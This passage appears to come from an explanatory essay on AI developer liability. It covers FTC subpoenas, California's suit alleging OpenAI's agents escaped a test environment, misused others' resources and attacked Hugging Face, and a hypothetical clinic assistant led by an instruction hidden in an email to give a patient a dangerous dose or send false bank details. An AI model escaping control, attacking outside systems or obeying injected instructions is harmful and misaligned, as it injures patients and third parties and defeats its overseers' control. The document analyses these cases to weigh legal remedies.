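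The FTC is investigating possible violations of consumer protection law by AI developers, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). It reportedly asked the two companies for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't mean that either company broke the law.

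This kind of enforcement encourages companies to keep their promises, but also to promise less. The FTC can check an attack success rate that a developer publishes, but it has very little to check when a competitor publishes nothing. Rules that require developers to disclose certain facts would reduce the advantage of publishing nothing.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws over an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The state never agreed to OpenAI's terms, so their liability caps and arbitration clauses don't bind it. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and endangering the public. No court has yet ruled on these accusations.

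The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that:

- OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.
- It knew its models could act destructively and deceptively, but deliberately left out or removed safeguards when it tested them.
- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped from the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources.
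- It learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later.
- It has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

OpenAI says it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem, and objects that the lawsuit singles it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

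This reply could weaken OpenAI's case if the other companies had identified the problem before July, because OpenAI would then have had more reason to expect an attack. But Anthropic began disclosing its own models' break-ins only on 30 July, after the attack on Hugging Face. Eighty losses of control would be strong evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack if it had known about many of them before July, but much weaker evidence if it found them afterwards. The alleged warning signs in the weeks before the attack are more directly relevant.

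OpenAI also can't defend itself just by showing that its precautions were normal for the industry. In the T.J. Hooper case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried such radios, but the court said that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

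Foreseeability usually depends on the general kind of harm, not its details. OpenAI may not have expected hundreds of agents to organise an attack together, but a court could still find that it should have expected that agents trained to hack would get out of a weak test environment. That finding may not be enough for the nuisance claim. In a 2017 case against companies that had sold lead paint, a California appeals court required proof that the companies actually knew of the hazard. The state may therefore have to show what people at OpenAI knew, as well as what they should have known.

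California's unfair competition law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, so the effect on OpenAI's incentives depends partly on how a court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents, the total would be at most $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. If it counted a million misled customers, the total could reach $2.5 billion. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than the smaller sum.

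Other lawsuits against OpenAI rely on negligence and product liability. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida's suit, filed in June, includes both. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Sam Altman, the chief executive, personally liable. Private plaintiffs have made similar claims, as in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a suit over the behaviour of another person who used the chatbot. If people who never accepted a developer's terms can sue over harm done by its users, the terms protect the developer much less.

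### Who pays when an assistant injures a patient

Suppose a developer sells clinics an assistant that reads patients' emails and sends them instructions about their medicines. Eve hides an instruction in an email to a clinic, and the assistant follows it and tells Bob to double his dose. Bob is hospitalized and loses $60,000 in medical costs and wages. The clinic pays the developer $200 a month under terms with a disclaimer, an indemnity and a cap like Adobe's.

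Under the terms alone, the clinic can recover at most $600, which is what it paid over three months. Bob has no contract with the developer, so he can't claim anything under the terms. He can still sue the developer for negligence, because he never agreed to the disclaimer. If he wins, the developer may use the indemnity to make the clinic pay, although many American courts require very clear wording before they let a company shift the cost of its own negligence.

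To win a negligence case, Bob has to prove that the developer took too little care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested a test for this. A precaution is reasonable if its cost, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose the flaw injures 20 patients a year across all the clinics and each loses $60,000, for a total of $1.2 million. A check outside the model that compares each dose with the prescription would cost $500,000 a year and prevent 15 of the injuries, saving patients $900,000. By Hand's test, the developer should add the check.

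Under the terms alone, the check would save the developer at most $9,000 a year (15 × $600), so the developer has almost no financial reason to add it. Under negligence, a developer without the check owes money to every injured patient who wins a case. Adding the check counts as reasonable care, so the developer would owe nothing, even to the five patients who would still get hurt. The check is therefore worth its cost if, without it, more than about 42% of injured patients would win.

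Under product liability, the developer must also compensate those five patients if the assistant was defective. The check then saves it at most $900,000, and pays for itself only if more than about 56% of injured patients win their cases. Negligence can give the developer a stronger reason than product liability does to take a precaution that courts already expect, provided patients win equally often under both.

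An injured person will probably struggle to prove negligence, because the developer holds most of the evidence about its own conduct. Under the EU's product liability directive, the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes one too difficult to prove. In the United States, courts haven't settled whether software counts as a product, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead.

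Product liability also gives developers a financial reason to take precautions that no court yet expects. Suppose a new technique costs $100,000 a year and would prevent three of the five remaining injuries, and those three cost patients $180,000 in total. Under negligence, a developer that already meets the standard of reasonable care saves nothing by adopting it. Under product liability, the technique pays for itself if more than about 56% of injured patients would win their claims.

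| Rule | Who pays for Bob's injury | The developer's reason to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Terms alone | Bob or the clinic, apart from up to $600 | Almost none |
| Negligence | The developer, if Bob proves it took too little care | Strong for precautions that courts expect, if patients can prove their cases |
| EU product liability | The developer, if the assistant was defective | Strongest overall, because it also rewards new precautions |

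These calculations assume that the developer can't pass the cost on. The directive protects Bob's claim from the terms, but it doesn't clearly stop the developer from using the indemnity to recover the money from the clinic. If national courts allow that, the developer has little reason to prevent the injury, unless clinics refuse to sign or can't pay. Legislators who want product liability to improve security would therefore need to limit such indemnities, as Newman and Sawicki propose for ordinary users.

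Bob also has much less protection if nobody gets hurt. Suppose Eve instead makes the assistant send him false bank details, and he pays her $3,000 that he owed the clinic. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, and American negligence law usually doesn't either. If the assistant sent Eve his medical records, he might have a claim under EU data protection law, but not under the directive. Stolen money and leaked files are the most likely harms from a misled email assistant, and the developer's terms often still determine how much it has to pay for them.
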